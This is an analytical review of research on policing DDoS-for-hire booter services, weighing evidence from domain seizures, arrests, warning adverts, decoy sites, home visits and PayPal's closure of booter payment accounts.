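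The Mirai estimate has different problems. A court sentenced all three of the botnet's creators on 18 September 2018, more than a month before the modelled fall begins. The worldwide figure of 40% also looks too high, because the estimates for the seven countries studied average only about 28% when weighted by each country's share of attacks. The researchers label the intervention "Mirai sentencing and other actions" and warn that other events may have disrupted the market at the time. They also report that the booters' own counters show no fall for one of the two sentencing effects, but they don't specify which.

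The researchers' conclusion that court cases have no consistent effect therefore seems right. They searched about 1.8 million messages from 236 chat channels and found no discussion of sentencing. Operators told them that they rarely noticed such cases, and that they would avoid the mistakes made by people who got caught. If sentences do reduce attacks briefly, the researchers think it may be because potential customers learn from news reports that DDoS attacks are illegal. Police can spread that message more cheaply through search advertisements.

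Arrests can still help stop an operator from reopening the next day. Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to reinforce it.

### Why operators quit

The 2021 article contrasts arrests with "infrastructural policing", which targets the services that an illicit market depends on and the few people who maintain them. It counts both the HackForums ban and the seizures of December 2018 as examples. The idea comes from the FBI's work against organised crime, in which agents arrested gang leaders and also disrupted the transport, accounting and money laundering that the gangs relied on. An FBI agent told the researchers that the December 2018 operation was also meant to stop operators from claiming that their business was legal.

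Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, explain why this kind of pressure might work. They interviewed booter operators and studied messages from hacking forums and chat channels, and found that most of the work was dull. Operators have to rent servers, move them when a hosting company bans the account, replace blocked payment accounts and answer customers' complaints. They also have to keep constantly updating the list of reflecting machines, which one former operator described as having to "scan, filter, then filter again" every four hours.

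Running a booter earns little respect, because hackers admire technical skill and the work takes very little of it. Customers notice the person maintaining the servers only when something breaks. Some operators enjoy the easy money at first, but the income and status soon stop growing while the chores continue, and many lose interest. A takedown adds to the chores and raises the risk of arrest, so operators who were only mildly committed may decide it is no longer worth the trouble.

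Some direct evidence supports this account. After the seizures of December 2018, several server managers said in chat channels that they were leaving. One told the interviewers that the risk no longer justified such tedious work. Some of these departures also hurt other booters, which had been reselling attacks from the managers' servers.

A blog post about the research, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, goes further, claiming that people are far more likely to leave cybercrime through burnout than through the justice system. That is plausible, given how few of them police arrest, but the interviews can't show how common burnout is. The researchers interviewed only nine booter operators, recruited through the booters' own websites and chat channels. Former operators may also find it easier to admit boredom than fear.

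The seizures of December 2022 were a larger test. Of the 48 booters that lost their domains, 23 never returned. Even if each of the seven people arrested had run a different one of those 23, 16 would have closed without an arrest. This supports the idea that disruption makes some operators quit, but it is weaker evidence that they quit out of boredom. The day after the seizures, one operator wrote that the income was risky and that more police action was coming, which sounds more like fear.

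The operators who stayed had much less trouble the second time. When police seized nine of the same booters again in May 2023, the median time between registering a new domain and having the site online was one hour. An hour's work every few months is unlikely to exhaust operators. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may remove only weakly committed operators, or that wearing down the rest would take many more takedowns.

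## Do warnings deter customers?

Search adverts warning that DDoS attacks are illegal may have stopped the number of attacks on British targets from growing in the first half of 2018, at a cost of a few thousand pounds. But a later study of seven similar campaigns in other European countries found no consistent effect. There is less evidence about home visits, warning letters and decoy DDoS-for-hire sites, and most of it concerns what customers say or which websites they visit.

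### The British search adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show warnings to people in Britain who searched for booters. *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022) quotes two of them, "DDoS is an offence in the UK" and "DDoS is illegal". Psychologists helped the agency design the adverts, which prominently displayed its name. The adverts linked to a page about the law, the consequences for victims and attackers, and legal ways to use computing skills.

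Only people aged 16 to 24 were supposed to see the adverts. If Google applied that limit accurately, the campaign missed many of the youngest customers, because the median age of people police refer to the agency's prevention team is 15.

An officer at the agency told Collier and colleagues that a search for a booter is often the first sign of criminal intent, and that police are "nowhere in his mind" when a teenager types it. The advert was meant to make him think of the police even if he didn't click on it. Google showed the adverts about 12,700 times in January 2018, and people clicked on them 517 times (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023, *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*). Clicks on such search terms typically cost $1 to $3, so that month's adverts would have cost roughly $500 to $1,500.

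### Britain compared with the United States

Collier and colleagues fitted straight lines to the number of attacks on British and American targets, before and during the campaign. They scaled both series to start at 100 in June 2016, so the slopes are probably in index points per week:

| Location of target | Slope in 2017 | Slope during the campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
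| United States | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |
| UK minus US | −2.1 | −6.9 | −4.8 |

The British slope fell to −0.1 points a week. If it had changed by as much as the American slope, it would have risen to 4.7, so the gap is 4.8 points a week. The 2021 article uses a slightly different period before the campaign and gets a similar result, with the British slope falling from 2.9 to 0.1.

The flat line represents a modest reduction from the earlier trend. British attacks were level until early 2017 and then grew by 3.2 points a week, so the index probably stood at about 270 when the campaign began. Attacks would then have been about 25% below the 2017 trend by the end of June 2018, and about 13% below it on average over the 26 weeks. That average shortfall equals about three and a half weeks' worth of British attacks. This is similar to what the December 2018 seizures achieved worldwide, but Britain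 receives only about 7% of recorded attacks.

The adverts could have produced this effect without deterring many people. Honeypots recorded roughly 5,000 attacks a week on British targets, so the shortfall had reached about 1,600 a week by the end. Subscribers to Asylum Stresser, the booter whose customer database leaked, launched about 120 attacks each. At that rate, losing 13 new subscribers a week would be enough, or about 40 if honeypots recorded only a third of attacks. Google showed the adverts nearly 3,000 times a week in January.

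### What one comparison country can show

American attacks grew faster during the campaign, which helps to rule out causes that the two countries share, such as seasonal variation. The Cambridge model of worldwide attacks puts June about 13% below January after allowing for the trend, so in either country a line fitted from January to June will tend to look flatter than one fitted to a whole year. The faster American growth also came despite the Webstresser seizure in April, which reduced attacks on American targets but not significantly on British ones.

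The comparison can't rule out other causes specific to Britain. The National Crime Agency was also visiting young people at home and running workshops at the same time. School holidays are another possible cause, because attacks rise when pupils are off school. American summer holidays begin earlier than British ones, which would have pushed up American attacks in June while British pupils were still in class.

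A single pair of countries also can't show how often their trends diverge by this much by chance, and Collier and colleagues published no margin of error for the slopes. They did find that attacks kept growing in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Russia until the Webstresser seizure. This makes an oddity in the American data an unlikely explanation, but there was still only one country with adverts.

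British attacks stayed flat for about two months after the adverts ended, then jumped in August 2018 and began to grow again. Collier and colleagues argue that the adverts deterred newcomers, who search for booters on Google, but had little effect on existing customers, who already know where to find them. In the University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure*, a researcher says the campaign appeared to "dramatically decrease" the number of new people getting involved.

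That is probably too strong. Most customers soon stop buying attacks, so a dramatic fall in newcomers would quickly have reduced the number of attacks, but the number only stopped growing. The adverts more likely deterred a minority of newcomers.

### Seven campaigns in other European countries

Dutch police ran similar adverts twice in 2021, then coordinated a campaign in six countries that began on 23 December. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated the two earlier Dutch campaigns and the winter campaigns in Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They left out the Dutch winter campaign because it started three weeks after the previous one ended. They used Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain as comparison countries and analysed 2,061,759 attacks recorded by the Cambridge honeypots.

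They used difference-in-differences, which in simplified form looks like this:

log(attacks) = country + week + *β* × treated + error

The country term accounts for lasting differences, such as the larger number of attacks on Germany than on Finland. The week term accounts for anything that affects all the countries at once, such as Christmas. The "treated" variable equals 1 in a country while its adverts are running and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures how far that country departed from the others during its campaign. *β* converts to a percentage in the same way as in the seizure studies.

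The method assumes that attacks in all the countries would have moved in parallel without the adverts. To check this, Moneva and Leukfeldt tested for the effect of an imaginary campaign just before each real one, and dropped comparison countries until they found no effect. This left three or four for each campaign.

The table shows their estimates. The approximate 95% ranges follow from the published standard errors and the number of countries in each comparison.

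| Country | Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | January to April 2021 | +6% | −24% to +46% |
| Netherlands | August to December 2021 | +30% | +4% to +61% |
| Denmark | December 2021 to March 2022 | −27% | −52% to +12% |
| Finland | December 2021 to March 2022 | +14% | −41% to +121% |
| Norway | December 2021 to March 2022 | −7% | −53% to +81% |
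| Portugal | December 2021 to March 2022 | −36% | −55% to −10% |
| Sweden | December 2021 to March 2022 | +3% | −31% to +55% |

Only two of the seven estimates are statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Moneva and Leukfeldt call the results mixed and conclude that police should not justify such adverts solely by their effect on attacks. Even if adverts do nothing, seven tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive. The simple average of the seven estimates is a reduction of about 5%.

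Neither of the significant results is very convincing. The Portuguese reduction disappears in a second model, which compares each week of the campaign with the week before it began. In that model, Portuguese attacks were 153% higher in the eighth week. Moneva and Leukfeldt explain that there were unusually few attacks in the reference week, and they consider the overall estimate easier to interpret.

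The Dutch increase may be exaggerated. Its baseline is only 17 weeks long and begins the day after the previous Dutch campaign ended, so any lingering effect of that campaign would have made the baseline too low.

Weekly counts in small countries also vary widely. In the second week of the winter campaign, around New Year, Danish attacks were 81% below the reference week and Swedish attacks were 251% above it, according to the model. The adverts are unlikely to have caused either change.

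### Why the British result looks better

Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that home visits may have caused some or all of the British effect. They also argue that a finding may not have been robust if it does not replicate in later data from the same honeypots.

But their study could not have detected an effect the size of the British one. The British campaign changed the trend in attacks, which takes time to produce a large difference in numbers. Over a 14-week campaign, the same change would reduce average attacks by only about 8%. Even in the most precise of the seven comparisons, only a reduction of about 19% or more would have been statistically significant.

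The trends look somewhat more favourable to the adverts. Moneva and Leukfeldt fitted lines to the weekly estimates and found that the trend in attacks turned downwards during the campaigns in Norway, Portugal and Sweden and the later Dutch campaign, and continued unchanged during the others. They did not test whether these changes were larger than chance would produce, and most of the lines cover 15 weeks or fewer.

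The campaigns also differed in content. All the British adverts warned about the law, while some of the later ones appealed to fairness or curiosity. The winter campaign also targeted hacking and software for secretly controlling other people's computers. In Norway, Google suspended the police's advertising account for an alleged breach of its rules, and the campaign ended several weeks early.

National adverts also miss attackers abroad. In a leaked database from the booter stresser.gg, 731 of the 1,521 attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, adverts that deterred a tenth of Dutch customers would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about a twentieth. British adverts would miss foreign attackers too, so this doesn't explain why the British result was better.

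The British adverts probably discouraged some newcomers, perhaps with help from the home visits. The European results don't refute this, but they make a large and reliable effect unlikely.

Experiments with other warnings also suggest that newcomers are easier to deter. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite an experiment in which some warnings halved visits to a "barely legal" pornography website. Warnings shown to hackers who had already broken into a computer did not reduce the number of break-ins, but did shorten them in some experiments. Some of those hackers may have been bots, which a warning cannot deter.

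### Which warnings people clicked on

The Dutch campaign of early 2021 was also a test of wording. For 14 weeks, Moneva and colleagues rotated four adverts among people who searched for any of 123 terms related to DDoS attacks and gaming. Google showed the adverts 71,475 times and people clicked 4,457 times, or 6.2% of the time. The table covers adverts that appeared in the top row of the search results:

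| Type of message | Headline, translated from Dutch | Share of showings that led to a click |
|---|---|---|
| Social | DDoS ruins it for everyone | 9.3% |
| Deterrent | A DDoS attack is illegal | 7.6% |
| Informative | Do you want to DDoS a game? | 7.0% |
| Reorienting | Play fair; losers do DDoS | 5.4% |

The social advert did significantly better than the deterrent one, though the difference was small. The test was not fully random, because Google does not offer random assignment. Google showed the social advert 19,678 times in the top row and the reorienting one 8,414 times, so some of the difference in clicks may reflect who saw which advert.

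Few of those who clicked read much of the page. About 85% of the 3,183 new visitors left immediately, and the rest stayed about 17 seconds on average. It made no difference whether the page featured a police officer or the head of an e-sports company. At around €2 a click, the campaign probably cost about €9,000, or nearly €20 for each of the roughly 480 new visitors who stayed.

Clicks on the warning ads are a poor measure of deterrence. People can read "A DDoS attack is illegal" and give up without clicking, and those who click on "Do you want to DDoS a game?" may be hoping to find a booter. Many of the people searching may never have intended an attack. The campaign's busiest day, 22 March, was also the day of a large attack in the Netherlands, so victims and people following the news were probably searching too.

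This campaign is also the first one in the table of attack estimates above, which shows a 6% increase in attacks that was not statistically significant. The ads' click rates were high by advertising standards, but attacks did not measurably fall.

### Decoy booters

The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters in preparation for the seizures of December 2022. They looked like ordinary booters and let visitors register, then showed them a warning about the law. The agency wanted to identify potential customers and make them less willing to trust any booter. It revealed the scheme in March 2023.

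Vu and colleagues estimate that the decoys received 7,001 visits in two months. The busiest day was 30 December 2022, with 1,234 visits, about a third as many as the seized booters and their replacements received together. Each decoy attracted about four times as many visits as the average seized or replacement site, but interest faded within about a week.

Those visits are evidence that the decoys reached people looking for a booter, but not that the decoys deterred them. A single person may account for several visits, and the logs recorded 6,849 moves from decoys to seized booters, which means many visitors kept looking. The decoys also ran at the same time as the seizures, so their separate effect on attacks is almost impossible to estimate.

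The main benefit of the agency's fake booter sites may have been to make real ones seem riskier. Forum members warned one another that the agency was using fake sites as traps, and customers who can't tell a real booter from a police one have a reason to avoid both.

### Do forum users see more risk?

Vu and colleagues looked for changes in attitude in 1,704 posts that 714 members of HackForums wrote between October 2022 and September 2023. In most posts about DDoS attacks after the December seizures, members either told others not to mention the subject or said that attacks were illegal. Some members feared arrest. Five years earlier, discussion had focused on how little skill and capacity British police had, and many people believed that booters were legal or that police ignored them.

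Police had joined these conversations. The National Crime Agency replied on HackForums to people asking for DDoS attacks and other cybercrime services, and Dutch police posted in booters' chat channels about the seized databases and upcoming action. Messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months.

The change in attitude seems real, but Vu and colleagues believe that HackForums members are now more interested in fraud and minor scams and are no longer a major customer base for booters. Few posts expressed fear of arrest. Attacks returned to their earlier level within about six weeks of the seizures, so any increase in fear was not enough to keep them down.

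### Home visits and letters

Police can also warn people individually after a leaked or seized database reveals who they are. In 2015, British police visited people who had registered with LizardStresser. Collier and colleagues put the number at about 50, while *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) reports 28 visits to customers, whose average age was 19. Registering with a booter is not an offence in Britain, so police visited some people they could not have prosecuted.

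Bada and colleagues invited 182 people to answer a survey. Each had received a visit or a warning letter, or had attended a workshop, between March 2018 and January 2020. The workshops were voluntary full-day events about the law and careers in computing, and parents or guardians accompanied the younger participants. Those who answered the survey reported less offending after the intervention than before.

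This is weak evidence that the warnings worked. The survey had no comparison group of similar people who received no warning, and offending tends to decline with age anyway. Police also intervene when someone has just done something to attract attention, so some improvement is likely afterwards. Respondents may also be reluctant to admit to new offences. Bada and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was small and relied on memory and self-reporting, and they recommend a randomised trial.

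People who attended workshops did not report significantly less offending than those who received only a visit or letter, although they valued the careers advice. Greater fear of detection or punishment also did not seem to deter people. If that holds more widely, a warning may work mainly by telling people that attacks are illegal, or by showing them that police know who they are.

One former booter operator described the second effect, telling Collier and colleagues that he quit after US law enforcement emailed him a warning and that a young person might take such a message as a second chance. This is a single case, and the interviewers were unlikely to meet people who ignored warnings and avoided researchers.

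Police used personal warnings on a much larger scale in the April 2026 operation, sending letters and emails to 75,000 people. The recipients were probably a small fraction of those behind the three million accounts in the databases police had obtained, so the rest could serve as a large comparison group. If police chose the recipients at random, or staggered the warnings, researchers could compare how many people in each group later used a booter. The comparison would be much harder if police chose the most active customers, who would probably have behaved differently from the rest even without a warning.

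## What happened when PayPal closed booters' accounts?

In summer 2014 PayPal acted against the accounts of 23 booters that researchers were monitoring. Within weeks most of them could take PayPal payments only occasionally, and seven had shut down. In August 2015 PayPal cut off vDOS, one of the largest booters, and by the following summer its monthly revenue had fallen by half. That effect lasted longer than any researchers have measured from a website seizure, but it comes from a single booter. No comparable estimate exists for attacks across the whole market.

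Vu and colleagues date the PayPal action to 2017, but that is the year a study of its effect on vDOS appeared.

### Why booters depended on PayPal

PayPal let booters take credit card payments without their own merchant account. Karami and colleagues estimated that a dedicated merchant account would cost $25,000 to $50,000 in upfront capital, fees and potential fines. One account could have cost Asylum Stresser more than its revenue over 18 months. It received 99.4% of that revenue through PayPal and the remaining $201 through MoneyBookers, its other payment method.

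Renewals made up 45% of Asylum's revenue, so losing PayPal would have threatened its income from existing subscribers as well as new ones. The obvious substitutes, the virtual currencies WebMoney and Perfect Money, were accepted by some booters but were less convenient because they did not allow customers from the United States. In an earlier version of their paper, Karami and colleagues reported that 48% of booter customers' PayPal accounts, and 44% of operators' accounts, logged in mainly from the United States. The figure for operators is less reliable because a few booters that kept opening replacement accounts could be responsible for much of it.

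Data from three booters suggest that customers were much less willing to pay in Bitcoin. Karami and colleagues call one of the booters "VDO", after the first three letters of its domain name, and it is almost certainly vDOS.

| Booter | Period | Payment methods | Users | Subscribers | Share who subscribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Stresser | October 2011 to March 2013 | PayPal, MoneyBookers | 26,075 | 3,963 | 15% |
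| vDOS | December 2014 to February 2015 | PayPal, Bitcoin | 11,975 | 2,779 | 23% |
| LizardStresser | December 2014 to January 2015 | Bitcoin only | 12,935 | 176 | 1.4% |

Payment methods probably explain only part of this gap. LizardStresser opened days after its owners knocked the Xbox and PlayStation networks offline at Christmas, and Karami and colleagues acknowledge that the news coverage may have led many people to register out of curiosity. The LizardStresser data also cover only two weeks, which gave users little time to subscribe. But more than 90% of the people who registered would have to have been merely curious for LizardStresser's subscription rate to match Asylum's.

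The vDOS figure is probably too high for a fair comparison. The researchers collected it by repeatedly recording who was logged in, so it leaves out people who registered and never came back. *WEIS 2017* (2017), Light Blue Touchpaper's notes from an academic workshop, reports that vDOS had 75,000 registered users over two years, of whom 10,000, or about 13%, paid.

LizardStresser's support tickets are more direct evidence that it lost customers because it didn't have PayPal. Of 225 tickets, 42 were about paying through PayPal, and one user wrote that they wanted to subscribe immediately but had no bitcoins. Even so, LizardStresser took $3,368 in its first two weeks, about as much as Asylum took in its best months. A booter with enough publicity could evidently make money from Bitcoin alone.

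### How the 2014 campaign worked

Karami and colleagues first used forum advertisements and web searches to find 60 booters that accepted PayPal. To take payment, each booter sent customers to PayPal's website through a link. The researchers wrote software that followed this link, logged in to PayPal and read the booter's account identifier from the code of the payment page. This did not require a purchase. The team bought subscriptions only for its separate measurements of attack traffic.

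The researchers watched these accounts for 47 days, from 22 April to 7 June 2014, to see how often they changed. They then began reporting the accounts and the booters' domain names to PayPal. PayPal restricted each account while it investigated, which stopped the operator from withdrawing or spending the balance. It suspended accounts that broke its rules, and also did its own search for other booters and accounts. The researchers kept monitoring until 24 July so that they could report new accounts too.

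The analysis covers 23 of the 60 booters. Before the campaign, these 23 used 119 accounts, which lasted an average of 7.8 days. In the seven weeks after it began, they opened 133 more, which lasted an average of 3.1 days. The booters replaced accounts at roughly the same rate as before, but because each account lasted less than half as long, the share of time when PayPal was unavailable rose from 20% to 63%. Only two booters avoided long interruptions, by opening 22 and 17 new accounts.

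The share of booters able to take PayPal payments fell from 70–80% to about 50% within two days. It reached a low of about 10% and then varied between 10% and 30%. Most of the other booters were still running without PayPal. Karami and colleagues use "active" to mean able to take PayPal payments, which is easy to misread. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), for example, reported that only about 10% of booters "were still active".

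Seven of the 23 booters closed. There is no normal closure rate to compare this with, because the study included only booters that used PayPal both before and after the campaign began, so none of them could have closed before then. But some booters linked their closure directly to PayPal. One told its customers that its owners had been paying for servers with their own money after PayPal shut them down several times.

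The selection rule could also hide part of the effect, because it excluded any booter that gave up PayPal as soon as the campaign started. The study did not measure attacks across these booters. KrebsOnSecurity published a graph showing that daily attacks by one of them, Infected Stresser, fell sharply.

### How booters responded

Most surviving booters added another payment method, usually Bitcoin, and linked to services where customers could buy bitcoins with a credit card or PayPal. A few turned to Google Wallet, which stopped processing payments for digital goods in March 2015.

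Others tried to keep using PayPal unnoticed. Some sent customers through an intermediate website so PayPal could not see which booter they came from, and a few of these changed the intermediate address with every new account. PayPal could then find the account only by visiting the booter and following its payment link. Some booters made customers open a support ticket to get payment details, which defeated the researchers' software but also put off customers who expected to subscribe automatically.

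Karami and colleagues infer that the alternatives were worse because booter operators kept using PayPal. Operators who could earn as much from Bitcoin would have had little reason to keep opening accounts that PayPal might freeze within days. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much revenue the booters lost.

The researchers also warn that the campaign was too short to show whether the effect would last, and there are signs that it did not. They still paid mainly through PayPal when they bought test subscriptions around December 2014. In the five months before August 2015, vDOS still received an average of $28,523 a month through PayPal. KrebsOnSecurity later described vDOS as one of the booters in the 2014 study, but vDOS is not on the study's list of 23, so the first campaign may have missed it.

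### What vDOS lost

The vDOS case is better documented, thanks to the booter's leaked database. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, in *Booted*, used this database to compare the business before and after it lost PayPal. It took more than $597,000 over two years. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) quotes the study's monthly figures, which make it possible to reconstruct roughly where the money came from:

| Payment method | Monthly average, March to July 2015 | August 2015 | Summer 2016 |
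|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal | $28,500 | $16,100 | almost none |
| Bitcoin | $9,000 | $15,300 | about $19,000 |
| Other payment processors | none | none | $1,700 in June, none in July |
| Total | $37,500 | $31,400 | just over $20,000 |

Revenue had been growing and peaked at more than $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted. In August, PayPal revenue was 44% below its earlier average, while Bitcoin revenue was 71% above its earlier average. The extra Bitcoin revenue made up for about half of the lost PayPal revenue in the first month.

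To take credit card payments, vDOS needed a company willing to process them. In September it found other companies to do this, and these brought in $18,167. Most soon stopped working with vDOS, probably because they discovered what it was selling, and by June 2016 its card income had fallen to $1,700.

The sudden changes in August are strong evidence that PayPal's action hurt vDOS. The evidence that it caused the whole decline over the next year is weaker, because there is no similar booter that kept PayPal to compare vDOS with. Rival booters or a general fall in demand could also have reduced vDOS's revenue.

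### Where the Bitcoin revenue came from

In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found that vDOS customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. According to the workshop notes on Light Blue Touchpaper, only 300 people moved from PayPal to Bitcoin. That is 3% of the 10,000 customers who ever paid. The true switching rate must be higher, because the 10,000 include people who never used PayPal or had stopped buying before August 2015.

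The notes were taken live and contain at least one obvious mistake. They list earlier Bitcoin revenue as $100,000, which is more than twice the booter's total revenue in its best month. The figure of 300 is therefore best treated as approximate.

Some of the customers who didn't switch would have left anyway, since most booter customers soon stop buying. Estimating how many were lost because of PayPal requires knowing how many would normally have renewed, and the published figures don't include that number.

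Meanwhile, vDOS took in an extra $10,000 a month in Bitcoin, roughly doubling its Bitcoin revenue. To account for that increase, the 300 customers who switched to Bitcoin would each have had to spend about $33 a month, which is possible but high for a service whose subscriptions started at $5. Much of the growth therefore probably came from new customers who paid in Bitcoin from the start. PayPal's action seems to have driven away many existing customers without stopping vDOS from finding others.

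### Was vDOS still profitable?

vDOS almost certainly remained profitable. Brunt and colleagues found that its costs were so low that nearly all of its revenue was profit. Even $20,000 a month was about ten times what Asylum had averaged, and the alleged operators kept vDOS open until their arrest in September 2016.

The vDOS owners' profits may have fallen by less than their revenue. An anonymous commenter on the KrebsOnSecurity article claimed that vDOS had been losing PayPal accounts for years and that less than half of the money in them reached the owners. If the owners had kept half of it, they would have made about $23,000 a month before August 2015, including Bitcoin, which is not much more than they were taking a year later. The claim is unverified but plausible, because the accounts in the 2014 study lasted only about a week even before the campaign.

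For victims, however, how much customers paid matters more than how much operators kept, because a customer could still have launched attacks even if PayPal later froze the payment.

### How far did attacks fall?

Brunt and colleagues report that vDOS attacks fell by about 40%, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. The combined time that victims spent under attack in each month of operation fell from five years to three. According to the workshop notes, the fall was smaller, at about 20%, and attacks lagged revenue by about a month.

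The attack records have large gaps, so Brunt and colleagues' count of 915,000 attacks over two years must leave out many. An earlier KrebsOnSecurity article says the operators appeared to have erased all records of attacks before the end of March 2016. The count also averages only about 38,000 attacks a month, fewer than in the final month, when the business was shrinking.

The starting point for the 40% fall is also uncertain. vDOS earned slightly over $30,000 in the month it launched nearly 100,000 attacks, so its revenue peaked in a different month. The month of nearly 100,000 attacks could even have been August 2015, after PayPal had begun to act. Brunt and colleagues say they probably missed the peak in attacks.

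Karami and colleagues collected data from the vDOS website on 138,010 attacks launched in about two months around the start of 2015, or roughly 70,000 a month. They estimated revenue at that time at $24,737 a month, which works out to a little under three attacks per dollar. The ratio was also about three in the month with nearly 100,000 attacks and in the final month. If it was the same when revenue peaked, vDOS was then launching about 125,000 attacks a month, and the number later fell by about half.

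But in the final month, vDOS was only about 15% below its level at the start of 2015. PayPal's action reversed several months of rapid growth and left vDOS slightly smaller than it was before that growth.

These figures cover attacks from vDOS alone, and customers who left may have bought attacks elsewhere. The main honeypot regression can't show whether they did, because it starts ten months after PayPal cut vDOS off. There is therefore fairly good evidence that payment pressure can damage a booter, but only weak evidence that it reduces attacks overall.

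### Now that booters take cryptocurrency

Vu and colleagues write that earlier interventions pushed booters from credit cards to cryptocurrency. They still think limiting convenient payment might disrupt the trade, but they rely on studies from the PayPal period and did not test this themselves. Little recent data exists on how much booters earn from each payment method.

Repeating the PayPal campaign would probably achieve much less today. PayPal could freeze the operator's balance and close the account, but no single company can do that to a Bitcoin address the operator controls. According to the workshop notes, action against payments may also become harder as Bitcoin gets easier to use. In 2015 a PayPal customer who wanted to keep using vDOS had to learn how to buy bitcoins. Many people who look for a booter today already know how, though buying bitcoins is probably still an obstacle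 for the youngest customers.

The move away from PayPal also didn't stop attacks from rising through 2017 and 2018. The market might have grown faster if customers had still been able to pay by card, but there is no good way to estimate how much faster.

It may still be possible to block some payments when customers buy cryptocurrency. The booters in the 2014 study sent customers who didn't own any to services that accepted cards or PayPal, and those services could refuse to send money to addresses known to belong to booters. But someone would have to keep finding the new addresses, as the researchers did with PayPal accounts, and a booter can create one in seconds for free. Customers could also avoid the check by moving the money through their own wallet first.

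## Where did booter customers and operators go after each intervention?

About half of the booters that police seized in December 2022 reopened under new names, most of them within days, but they drew far fewer visitors than before. The number of attacks still recovered in about six weeks. The most likely reasons are that the heaviest customers followed their booters to the new names, that small new booters picked up other customers, and that part of the drop was a Christmas lull that would have ended anyway. Over the longer term, attackers moved from reflection attacks to botnets, and the trade moved from one large forum to many chat channels.

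### Operators reopened quickly

Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 came back. All 11 seized in May 2023 did too. Vu and colleagues followed the booters' Telegram channels to learn their new addresses and timed each return:

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that reopened | 25 of 48 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time from seizure to reopening | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Mean time from seizure to reopening | 66 hours | 50 hours |
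| Median time from registering a new domain to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Seized domains registered through US companies | 88% | 69% |

The median return time of 19 hours covers only the 25 of 48 booters that returned. Including the 23 that never did raises the median to about the longest return time.

Most operators kept their site's name and changed only the domain ending, for example from .us to .org. They erased their logs, asked customers to register again and added free days to subscriptions to compensate for the interruption. Some had bought spare domains in advance. In May 2023, operators got their sites working sooner after registering a new domain but took longer overall to reopen, perhaps because some waited to see what police would do next.

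Some operators also moved their domains to where American courts could not easily reach them. The share registered through US companies fell between the two waves, although the second wave's share is based on only 13 domains. Police control of a seized domain is also temporary. The seized domains' registrations lapsed in August 2023, and criminals can sometimes buy lapsed domains again.

Arrests seem to have affected who came back. Krebs on Security (2023) links five booters to people charged in December 2022, and none of the five is on the list of domains seized the following May. By contrast, the U.S. Justice Department's *Federal Authorities Seize 13 Internet Domains Associated with 'Booter' Websites* describes ten of the 13 domains on that list as "reincarnations" of services seized in December. But police rarely arrest the operator. Markovic (2026) reports in *FBI takes down one of the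 longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* that American authorities charged twelve people in eight years and seized more than 100 domains.

### NightmareStresser

NightmareStresser stayed in business for almost four years after its first seizure. Just before the December 2022 operation, it was the fifth most active booter, with 5,003 attacks a day by its own count. Krebs on Security (2022) lists its domain among those seized. Twelve days after the seizure, it was running under a new name and reporting 1,766 attacks a day, 65% fewer, according to Light Blue Touchpaper.

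One booter service was not among those seized in May 2023. By April 2026 its operators were advertising it as the "longest-running" platform of its kind. Its new address differed from the seized one only by a hyphen. The FBI seized its domains again in September 2026. Greig reports that the Justice Department declined to say whether it had made any arrests, so the operators may be free to open the site a third time.

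The service probably never regained its earlier size. Prosecutors say that customers have used it for hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks since 2022, according to Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (2026). At 1,766 attacks a day, the total would have reached about 2.4 million by September 2026. Either business shrank further, the site's counter was inflated, or investigators could document only some of the attacks.

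Mythical Stress, another name on the May 2023 list, also reappeared. US authorities seized a site with that name in April 2026. But a familiar name doesn't prove that the same people are behind a site, because anyone can copy an established name to attract customers. The FBI arrested the operator of Quantum Stresser in December 2018, yet a booter with that name was among those seized in December 2022.

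### Most visitors tried only one seized site

The logs of visits to the seized domains contain 653,107 internet addresses. About 25% of these were used to visit more than one seized site, from which Vu and colleagues infer that at least a quarter of users already knew more than one booter.

The 75% may include customers who went on to a working booter, because the logs don't show visits to sites that police had left alone. The logs also include people who were only curious about the news. And a customer whose internet address changed between visits would appear as several people who had each tried one site.

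Just after the December seizures, many visitors kept trying to reach the seized sites. The average session contained about 150 requests, and many visitors switched browsers, apparently hoping the site would load in another. Visitors to the largest booters seldom went on to another seized site. Only one of the ten booters that people most often tried next was among the ten largest.

Customers can easily switch when a single booter fails. Booters often go offline for reasons unrelated to police. Collier and colleagues found that when this happened in March 2018, other booters absorbed the lost business and the total number of attacks stayed level. After a police takedown, however, the rush of new customers can overwhelm small booters' servers, so their attacks stop working. This may be one reason the effect of a takedown lasts for weeks even though so many operators return within days.

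Customers were less willing to change how they paid. Collier and colleagues cite a finding that only 11% of the vDOS customers who had used PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

### Reopened sites lost more visitors than attacks

Similarweb estimates that the booters seized in December 2022 had together received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the seizures. Two weeks after the seizures, the sites that had reopened together received about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the fall at 80–90%, although their rounded daily figures imply 75–80%. Part of the fall came from the 23 booters that never reopened, so the average returning booter lost less than the total suggests.

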